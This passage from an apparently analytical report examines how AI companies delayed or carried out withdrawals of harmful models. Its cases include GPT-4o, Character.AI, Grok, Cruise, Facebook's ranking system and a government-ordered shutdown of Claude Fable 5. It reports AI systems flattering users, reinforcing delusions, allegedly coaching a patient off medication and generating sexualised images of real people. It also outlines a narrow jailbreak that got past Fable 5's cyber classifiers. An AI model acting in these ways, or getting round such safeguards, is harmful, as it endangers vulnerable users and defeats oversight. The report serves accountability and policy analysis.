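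*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to customers cancelling, but OpenAI has not published how many did. OpenAI restored the model only for paying customers, which fits a commercial motive because only they had subscriptions to cancel. Computing costs may also explain the restriction. Altman said in the same week that OpenAI limited GPT-4.5, another old model, to its most expensive plan because the model needed a lot of processors.

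Two studies examined why users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user ran a creative business with the model as a "partner" and called its sudden removal a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and nearly three-fifths of the posts fitted none of Lai's categories.

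Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the user's relationship with the model, and 28% said it had no adequate substitute. Only about 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about finding an alternative. Wu used another OpenAI model to sort the posts, so the percentages may be somewhat inaccurate. People who post under a protest hashtag are the ones who care most, so neither study can show what ordinary customers thought.

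Users' attachment to a model is a kind of downstream dependence that a fallback does not easily solve. An insurer can move its claims work to another model once that model performs equally well, but a person who thinks of a model as a friend may not want a better one. Lai notes that when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users reacted as though their companions had died. OpenAI had a substitute for GPT-4o that experts considered safer, but many users refused to accept it.

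The same quality that makes a product harmful can also make users attached to it, and their attachment can make it harder to withdraw. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' preferences between pairs of answers, which helped produce a model that affirmed people's feelings. That affirmation could reinforce a delusion in one person and win the loyalty of another. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards such attachment as a safety problem in itself, because it leads users to oppose the model's removal. Training on users' approval is enough to create this attachment, even if the model doesn't intend it.

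*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) also describes attachment theories as a basis for treating the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. The work-related complaints in Lai's study suggest that this is only partly right. Removing GPT-4o may also have endangered some users. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, feared that removing it could lead some users to kill themselves. No study has measured how often either happens, so OpenAI could not assume that the fastest withdrawal would be the safest.

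### Patching a model that OpenAI knew was harmful

OpenAI next tried to limit the harm while keeping GPT-4o on sale, by moving distressed users to a safer model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Many of the protesters resented this, and about 8% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about such interventions.

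After GPT-5's release, OpenAI also examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates covered ChatGPT as a whole and do not show that GPT-4o or any other model caused the symptoms.

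In late October Altman told users in a livestream that GPT-4o was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want." He also said that some users loved it, and promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. He had now acknowledged that the model was harming people, though he may still have believed that the patches had reduced the danger. Two weeks earlier he had said that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues.

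In the same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, saying that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This is the closest public evidence of a link between safety changes at OpenAI and a commercial target, but it does not mention GPT-4o. OpenAI also kept GPT-5 as the default despite the complaint, when it could have made GPT-4o the default again if it had cared only about daily use.

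### Retirement after the money had mostly gone

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other old models from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that its newer models now offered the warmth and creativity that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention harm, but people who knew about the decision told the *Journal* that officials had also said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes.

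The decision was therefore partly a retirement and partly a withdrawal. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirmed that developers could still use the removed models through the API. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's on 17 February but kept an older one from November 2024. Businesses could still build products on that version after OpenAI had judged the model too risky for its own app.

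By this time OpenAI had little revenue to lose by removing GPT-4o. To Vima reports that 0.1% of users could mean hundreds of thousands of people, each paying at least $20 a month. If 500,000 of them had been on the cheapest eligible plan and all had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $120 million a year, or about 0.6% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue it had reached in December. Most would probably have stayed with a newer model. The possible loss had been harder to judge in August, because GPT-4o had been the default until the day OpenAI removed it.

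A commercial explanation would predict that order of events. OpenAI gave way when it might have lost many subscribers and held firm when it could lose only a few. The company's own explanation, that it wanted users to have time to move and that most of them had done so, predicts the same thing. By February newer models had also taken on some of the qualities that people liked, so removal was less harmful to users and cheaper for OpenAI. The protest was no quieter. Wu found more posts around the final removal than at any other time, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, but the company did not reverse its decision.

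In early February a California judge consolidated 13 cases against OpenAI over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. By June the California proceeding included at least 18 related suits, and Florida had become the first US state to sue the company. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) describes a claim that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week so that it could release GPT-4o a day before a Google event. If the plaintiffs prove this, it would show that competition affected the original release as well.

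OpenAI denies responsibility. It attributed any harm to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The courts have not settled the matter. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut to proceed alongside a related state case, Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The judge ruled on whether the two cases overlapped and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) shows that families were still waiting in December to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

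Jay Edelson, who represents some of the families, said OpenAI should have acted sooner, and lawyers suing the company credit their cases with pushing it to remove the model. The lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason to act because they would have raised the share of the harm it could expect to pay for. But the announcement does not mention the lawsuits, and the model's falling use would have led to its retirement eventually.

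OpenAI's two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT gave attached users some time to adjust, but it also left the model available to anyone it was harming. In a more recent lawsuit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o designed a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication. She took her last dose around 10 February 2026 and died on 12 February, the day before OpenAI removed the model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If the dates are right, nearly half of the plan fell within the notice period. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI said Wan had used a model that it has since discontinued.

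### Changes under outside pressure

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had killed himself that February, sued the company over his conversations with one of its chatbots. The company responded with patches, including a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, 13 months after the lawsuit. Those users could still make videos and stories with its characters.

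The company said it was responding to news reports and to regulators' questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers, even when filters work perfectly. By then it faced several lawsuits and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Two senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors the day before the announcement. The company said fewer than 10% of its users were minors. It permanently gave up a real part of its business, which none of the earlier companies had done, but it kept its adult users, who accounted for most of its use. Without internal records, outsiders cannot tell whether the company waited because of revenue or because it expected the filters to work.

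Elon Musk's company xAI faced a similar choice, and its response seems more commercial. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the images showed children. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers, but people could still make images elsewhere for free. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

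X later said that limiting the feature to paid accounts would help it hold abusers accountable, which is plausible because such accounts are easier to trace. But the restriction left the harmful function available to paying customers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations. On 14 January, about two weeks after the complaints became widespread, X said that it would stop everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit real people into revealing clothing. The engineers evidently did not need months to block the function, so the company could probably have acted sooner.

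Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, stopped its driverless service only after a regulator intervened. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for three more weeks. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Two days later Cruise halted driverless service in every other city, saying it needed to rebuild public trust.

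Cruise shows that current revenue can be a poor measure of what a company fears losing. It earned little from fares and was costing GM hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter, so taking the cars off the road might even have saved money in the short run. GM valued Cruise for what it hoped the business would become, and in 2021 forecast that it would bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. An outside law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators for the company's failure to tell officials that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. The firm did not find that employees had intended to mislead officials, though Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

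### Facebook's record of its own reasons

The best evidence of motive comes from an older AI product, the system that chooses which posts Facebook's users see. In 2018 Facebook changed the system to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The system scored each post by the responses it was likely to attract. A like was worth one point, for example, and a reshare or an emoji reaction such as anger was worth five. The system also favoured posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains.

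Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave thousands of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing its findings in September 2021. According to the documents, publishers and political parties had complained that the new ranking rewarded outrage, and Facebook's researchers had found that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. The researchers proposed reducing the extra weight the ranking gave to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares.

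Facebook made that change for political and health posts in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then discussed a wider change with the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. She told colleagues in a note afterwards that he was open to testing it, but that the company would not introduce it if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions, an engagement measure.

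Facebook defended the ranking change as a way to improve people's well-being by showing them more from friends and family. It could point to some sacrifice, because Zuckerberg said in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. But the documents show that the company had worried about a decline in posting and commenting before it changed the ranking. An executive could value those interactions for their own sake, but Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020 from advertising, which depends on people continuing to use the service.

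The harm that companies feared from changing a product sometimes did not occur. Facebook reduced the weight it gave the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to documents described by the *Washington Post*, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material, and were just as active as before. Managers who resist a change because they expect it to hurt the business can fail to learn that it would have done little harm.

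### What the cases can and cannot prove

| Case | Harm | First known warning | Time to action | What the company removed | Who forced it | Revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Racist and abusive messages | Users' posts within hours | 16 hours | The whole chatbot | Nobody, though the public criticised it | None |
| Galactica, 2022 | Convincing but false science | Scientists' complaints after release | Three days | The public demonstration | Nobody, though scientists criticised it | None |
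| Gemini images, 2024 | False historical images | Users' complaints | Days | Images of people, for six months | Nobody, though the public criticised it | Probably little |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Flattery that validated doubts and anger | Testers' objections before release | Three days to start the rollback | The update | Nobody, though users complained | Little, since ChatGPT stayed on sale |
| GPT-4o itself, 2025–26 | Alleged part in delusions and suicides | Emails to OpenAI's leaders, March 2025 | Five months to the first removal, 11 to the last | Access in ChatGPT, with some API access left | Nobody directly, though families sued | Unknown in August 2025, perhaps $120 million a year at the end |
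| Character.AI, 2025 | Alleged part in teenagers' suicides | Lawsuit, October 2024 | 13 months | Open-ended chat for minors | Lawsuits, regulators and lawmakers | Fewer than 10% of users |
| Grok image editing, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Complaints around the new year | About two weeks | Editing of real people into revealing clothing | Several governments | Undisclosed |
| Cruise, 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian | The accident | 22 days | Driverless service | California's regulator | Few fares, but large hopes |
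| Facebook ranking, 2018–20 | Spread of divisive and false posts | Publishers' complaints, 2018 | About 18 months to a partial change | Extra weight for some reshared posts | Nobody, though staff pressed for it | An unknown part of $86 billion a year |

Companies generally acted faster when they had less to lose, as would be expected if commercial interests made them reluctant to act. Only the Facebook documents show managers weighing a specific remedy against a measure of engagement. The next strongest evidence concerns GPT-4o. OpenAI gave user data more weight than its testers' objections, restored the model for paying customers after they protested, and kept selling it after Altman had acknowledged the harm. But it also gave most users a safer default and moved sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o. Grok's restriction to subscribers suggests a commercial motive but doesn't prove one.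 The public record shows that Character.AI and Cruise delayed, but reveals little about why.

Companies may act more slowly on harms that are harder to see, which could explain part of the pattern. Anyone could see from a screenshot that Tay was abusive or that Gemini had generated historically inaccurate images. GPT-4o's conversations were private, and a doctor might struggle to say whether the model had caused a particular crisis. Grok's case counts partly against this explanation. Its images were public and obviously harmful, yet xAI first limited the image function to paying users and blocked it for everyone on X only after governments intervened.

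These cases are also a biased sample. Faults that companies quickly and quietly fix go unreported, so the famous cases make companies look more reluctant to act than they are. The sample also leaves out harm that nobody traced to a product, which makes companies look better, since they never had to decide what to do about it. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, note that research on abandoned AI systems mostly covers those that had already reached users, and that outsiders seldom see decisions to stop earlier. They also found that organisations often abandon AI systems for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as cost or a lack of suitable data, so a company that removes a product promptly is not always acting on ethical grounds.

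Cases with good evidence of motive are even rarer, because they depend on employees talking, plaintiffs suing or someone leaking documents. A company with loyal staff and no lawsuits could make the same choices as Facebook and leave no public record of its reasons. OpenAI was not looking for distressed users in early 2025, and it learned of the problem partly because some of them wrote to its chief executive.

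## The government-ordered withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In most of the cases so far, the company removed only part of a product or took months to act. In June 2026, however, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had ever offered the public, less than five hours after receiving a letter from the US government. The episode is a natural experiment because the government forced a change that researchers could not have arranged. It let outsiders see how quickly a developer can withdraw a leading model, whether or not it wants to.

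Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and released it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use, so smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. A technique for getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

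### Three days on sale

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, found a jailbreak within two days of the launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

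Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the time of the government's first demand, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter. Willison (2026) timed the cut-off by running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering.

| Date and Eastern time | Event |
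|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Willison's requests to Fable 5 begin to fail |
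| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The cut-off came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter. The switch itself took no longer than that, and Anthropic also had to use some of that time to work out what the letter required. Willison could still use the model at 9:01 pm, after the company had announced that it was removing the model.

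Restoring the model took much longer. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. The company then trained a new classifier with the government's help. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said the government had withdrawn the controls because of a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

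### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes Lutnick's instruction that Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person" wherever located. He did not order the company to switch anything off. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export," so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as, for example, a Canadian using Fable 5 in Chicago.

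Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. But the order took effect immediately, and the company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Verification is harder when a business builds a model into its own software, because the model's developer may see only the business's account and not the person typing. Lutnick had also threatened criminal and civil penalties, so guessing users' nationality would have been risky.

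The partial return of Mythos 5 supports this explanation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter of 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort those employees by nationality. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of approved companies and federal agencies at more than 100. The government could list these customers because Mythos 5 was a restricted product, but it could not list everyone who used Fable 5, which was public and stayed off until the controls ended.

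The order's legal basis was uncertain. Export controls had not previously covered remote access to a model, according to Mayer Brown, and the Commerce Department had concluded in three published opinions that using software over the internet was not an export. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, yet it complied with this order the same evening. The threat of penalties seems to have been enough to make Anthropic withdraw the model quickly, even though the order might not have survived a legal challenge.

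### What customers met

After the cut-off, Willison's script received the error message "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." Opus 4.8 was an older and less capable Anthropic model that remained on sale. Requests for Fable 5 did not switch to Opus 4.8 automatically, so a program that specified Fable 5 by name would fail until somebody changed the name, unless its developers had already set up a fallback.

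Companies that resold Fable 5 also had to suspend it. GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on 12 June and apologised, but said the other Claude models still worked. The software company Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" access would return. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* attributed its suspension to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and did not mention the government. The gateway's automatic model selection skipped Fable 5, so customers who relied on it may hardly have noticed, while those who requested the model directly got an error.

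Since the launch, when Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they had sent it to Opus 4.8 and told the user, according to aicentral's *Grounded*. Many customers had therefore already received some answers from Opus 4.8, and almost all of them must have used some other model the week before.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes European politicians who compared AI to electricity and warned that another country could now unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, but his statement is not evidence that the hospitals depended on the model or that any patient was harmed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)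 reports that losing the models weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, which suggests that an older model was a poorer substitute in specialised security work.

Neither Anthropic's statements nor the accounts in *Fortune* and Reuters give figures for lost revenue, disrupted work or departing customers. The company's revenue kept growing rapidly, which suggests that customers did not leave in large numbers, but growth that fast could hide a substantial loss.

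Demand for Fable 5 also outlasted the interruption. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reports that a week after the model's return, Anthropic moved it from ordinary subscriptions to a pay-per-use system. An engineer at the company said the model would return to standard plans when capacity allowed. If capacity was equally short in June, Anthropic probably put the computers Fable 5 had been using to other work.

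Investors worried more about future orders than about the lost sales. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that the restrictions would be bad for US technology companies if they proved more than temporary.

### The hours before the letter

Until the letter arrived, Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5 voluntarily, and senior officials were asking it to. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a Politico report (Cai and Haslett, 2026), describes three calls between officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Officials said they had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof." Amodei replied that the jailbreak was specific and did not unlock all of the model's capabilities. In a longer version of the report, *Inside What Led the White House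 to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), he asks for more time and information but does not commit to withdrawing the model.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to the company said that it had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only a demand to remove Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Both accounts are consistent with Anthropic declining to withdraw the model on the evidence it had.

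Honest doubt could explain that decision. Anthropic had little time, and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had also told officials about the launch in advance, and a source close to the company said the officials had not objected. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hesitate. Fable 5 was three days old, and the company had recently raised $65 billion and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Nobody has published a record of how its managers weighed these considerations.

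Compensating Anthropic for all its losses might not have changed its answer. The company maintained that Fable 5 was no riskier than models already on sale, and it feared the precedent as well as the lost sales. According to Herrera and Nolan's source, Anthropic had complied quickly a few weeks earlier when the government asked it to cut off a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos. But removing one customer costs far less than withdrawing a flagship product.

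Still, it was unusually easy for Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily on 12 June. An older model was ready, customers had barely adopted the new one, and members of the cabinet were pressing Amodei by telephone. If Anthropic wanted stronger evidence even then, a company with a more established product would probably want evidence at least as strong.

### Whether a narrow jailbreak justified the recall

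Officials gave more than one reason for the order. Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In public, Sacks emphasised the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported concern that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had first threatened export controls over access to Mythos abroad a couple of weeks earlier.

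Suspicions about who was using Mythos could justify restricting Mythos, but not, by themselves, withdrawing Fable 5, whose safeguards were meant to block the dangerous abilities. The case for withdrawing Fable 5 therefore depended on whether the jailbreak defeated those safeguards.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked a specific behaviour, whereas a universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of harmful ones. The company objected that a narrow jailbreak was not a good enough reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." It added that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments," because every safeguard in use has some narrow weakness.

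The technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic. By its account, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that its own Opus 4.8 and two models from other companies, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm from this technique.

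These tests were Anthropic's own, but at least one outside expert agreed with its conclusion. Anthropic chose to show Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. They included leaders at Nvidia, which has a stake in the outcome because it sells chips to AI developers.

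Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the model's full cyber abilities, which would contradict Anthropic's account of a less serious problem. The public has only anonymous descriptions of the NSA's findings, so outsiders cannot check them. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call. He also said the letter had not needed the review by other departments that a licence application can receive.

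Even weak evidence might justify a short withdrawal while experts investigate. As the earlier calculations showed, a precautionary shutdown costs little if customers come back, and Fable 5's customers could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime. On the evening of 12 June, the government had a reasonable case for withdrawing the model for a few days. Its case for keeping the model off for 18 days was weaker, unless its undisclosed evidence was much stronger than Amazon's report.

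A large user base is a reason both for and against a recall. Withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people causes more disruption, but more people can also exploit a dangerous fault in it. Anthropic did not say how many of those hundreds of millions had used Fable 5 during its three days on sale.

Its warning about the industry was sound if the government meant to demand perfect safeguards. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that officials were demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. But an administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That standard would have blocked only the most capable models, at least until more developers reached the same level. The government also eventually accepted a fix that blocked one known bypass technique, without requiring protection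 against all others.

OpenAI's next release partly tests the prediction. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and began with a small group of vetted partners. The government slowed that launch without stopping it. The test is only partial because OpenAI was following a request about a new release, and no official had applied the jailbreak standard to GPT-5.6.

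Anthropic's objection also served its interests, since a rule that made recalls rare would protect its revenue and planned share sale. A company trying to avoid a costly withdrawal would have said much the same thing. However, Anthropic had warned when it launched Fable 5 that people would probably find jailbreaks, so it did not invent the argument after the order. It had also annoyed customers by setting the classifiers to block many harmless requests and by requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

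The government's motives were open to suspicion because of its dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, though Sacks denied any connection. Amazon's conduct is the hardest to explain by financial self-interest, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and its report helped take the company's best product off the market. That makes Amazon's concern more credible, but Jassy had also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models.

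After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed that developers score jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right, but perhaps higher on ease of use, because it needed no elaborate prompt. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids, Anthropic promised to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirmed the severity. These could include withdrawing the model, but the proposal does not mention withdrawal.

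### An easier case than most

Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have redesigned their work around it or dismissed the staff it replaced. GPT-4o's users had had more than a year to grow attached to it when OpenAI first removed it, and their protests led OpenAI to restore it for paying customers. The Fable 5 withdrawal therefore shows that a developer can end access quickly, but it is a poor guide to what would happen after customers had depended on a model for years.

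The fallback also depended on which models the government restricted. Anthropic's tests suggest that Opus 4.8 could do everything that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If officials had treated that ability as the danger, they would have had to restrict Opus 4.8 too, and probably every other Claude model. Customers would then have needed another company's product, and some of those products had the same ability. A fault in a training method shared by all of a developer's models could also remove the fallback.

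A government order also makes a withdrawal easier for a company to justify. Anthropic could tell its customers that the law required the withdrawal, and Vercel's notice cited the government's directive. A company that chooses to withdraw a model has to defend that choice to customers and investors, some of whom may conclude that its products are unreliable. Customers may therefore have been more forgiving in June than they would be after a voluntary withdrawal.

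Law firms quickly advised businesses to prepare for a repeat. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* warned them not to let anything critical depend on a single tool or model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) recommended finding every system that could call a leading model, including through a supplier's software. Some systems adopt the newest model automatically, so a business might depend on a model it never chose. The firm also suggested recording when access ended and which substitute took over.

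Greenberg Traurig cautioned that switching models could cause problems. A business might first have to check its promises to customers, its rules on handling data, and any regulations for its industry. An insurer, for instance, might need to test whether the substitute assesses claims in the same way. It could run this test in advance, but not in the few hours Fable 5's customers had.

When Fable 5 returned, Vercel also advised its customers to set up fallbacks, because the stricter classifiers would interrupt some routine coding. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) presented fallbacks as a way to keep everyday requests running. They would also help in a withdrawal, provided that the substitute did not share the fault that led to it.

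An older model from the same developer is usually the easiest fallback to install, since the customer already has a contract and the software needs little change. A model from another developer offers more protection but takes more work to test and maintain. Preparing a fallback reduces the harm done when a supplier withdraws a dangerous model. But the business pays the whole cost, while some of the benefit goes to strangers the model might have hurt, so businesses will probably prepare less than would be best for society.

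## Promises to pause, and the pauses of 2026

In May 2024, two years before Anthropic switched off Fable 5 under government pressure, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks would make it add safeguards, pause or withdraw a model. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below a certain limit. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set the limits themselves.

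Four more companies later joined, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight include conditions for halting development. These conditions apply when a model gains a dangerous ability before the company has suitable safeguards. Meta, for example, promises to stop development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk and the company cannot reduce that risk.

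A company can keep a promise to halt its deployment plans by delaying a launch, which is much easier than taking a product away from businesses that rely on it. Under its 2025 framework, Anthropic would also withdraw a deployed model that it could not make safe enough by other means, and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. The company expected that this would rarely be necessary.

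### Vague promises

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, graded the twelve frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores every company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

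These totals measure what companies have written down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. The benchmark is also demanding, and it comes from an earlier proposal that one of the assessors, Siméon Campos, helped write.

The assessors' findings about wording matter more for withdrawal. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe". A company whose trigger for withdrawal is equally vague can leave a harmful product on sale without clearly breaking its promise.

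Few companies had anyone independent to enforce the promises. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. In the product-launch experiments described earlier, executives who set their own stopping rule were little better at stopping than those who had none. A developer that writes its own framework and judges its own model is in much the same position as the executives who set their own rule.

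### How Anthropic changed its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, originally committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

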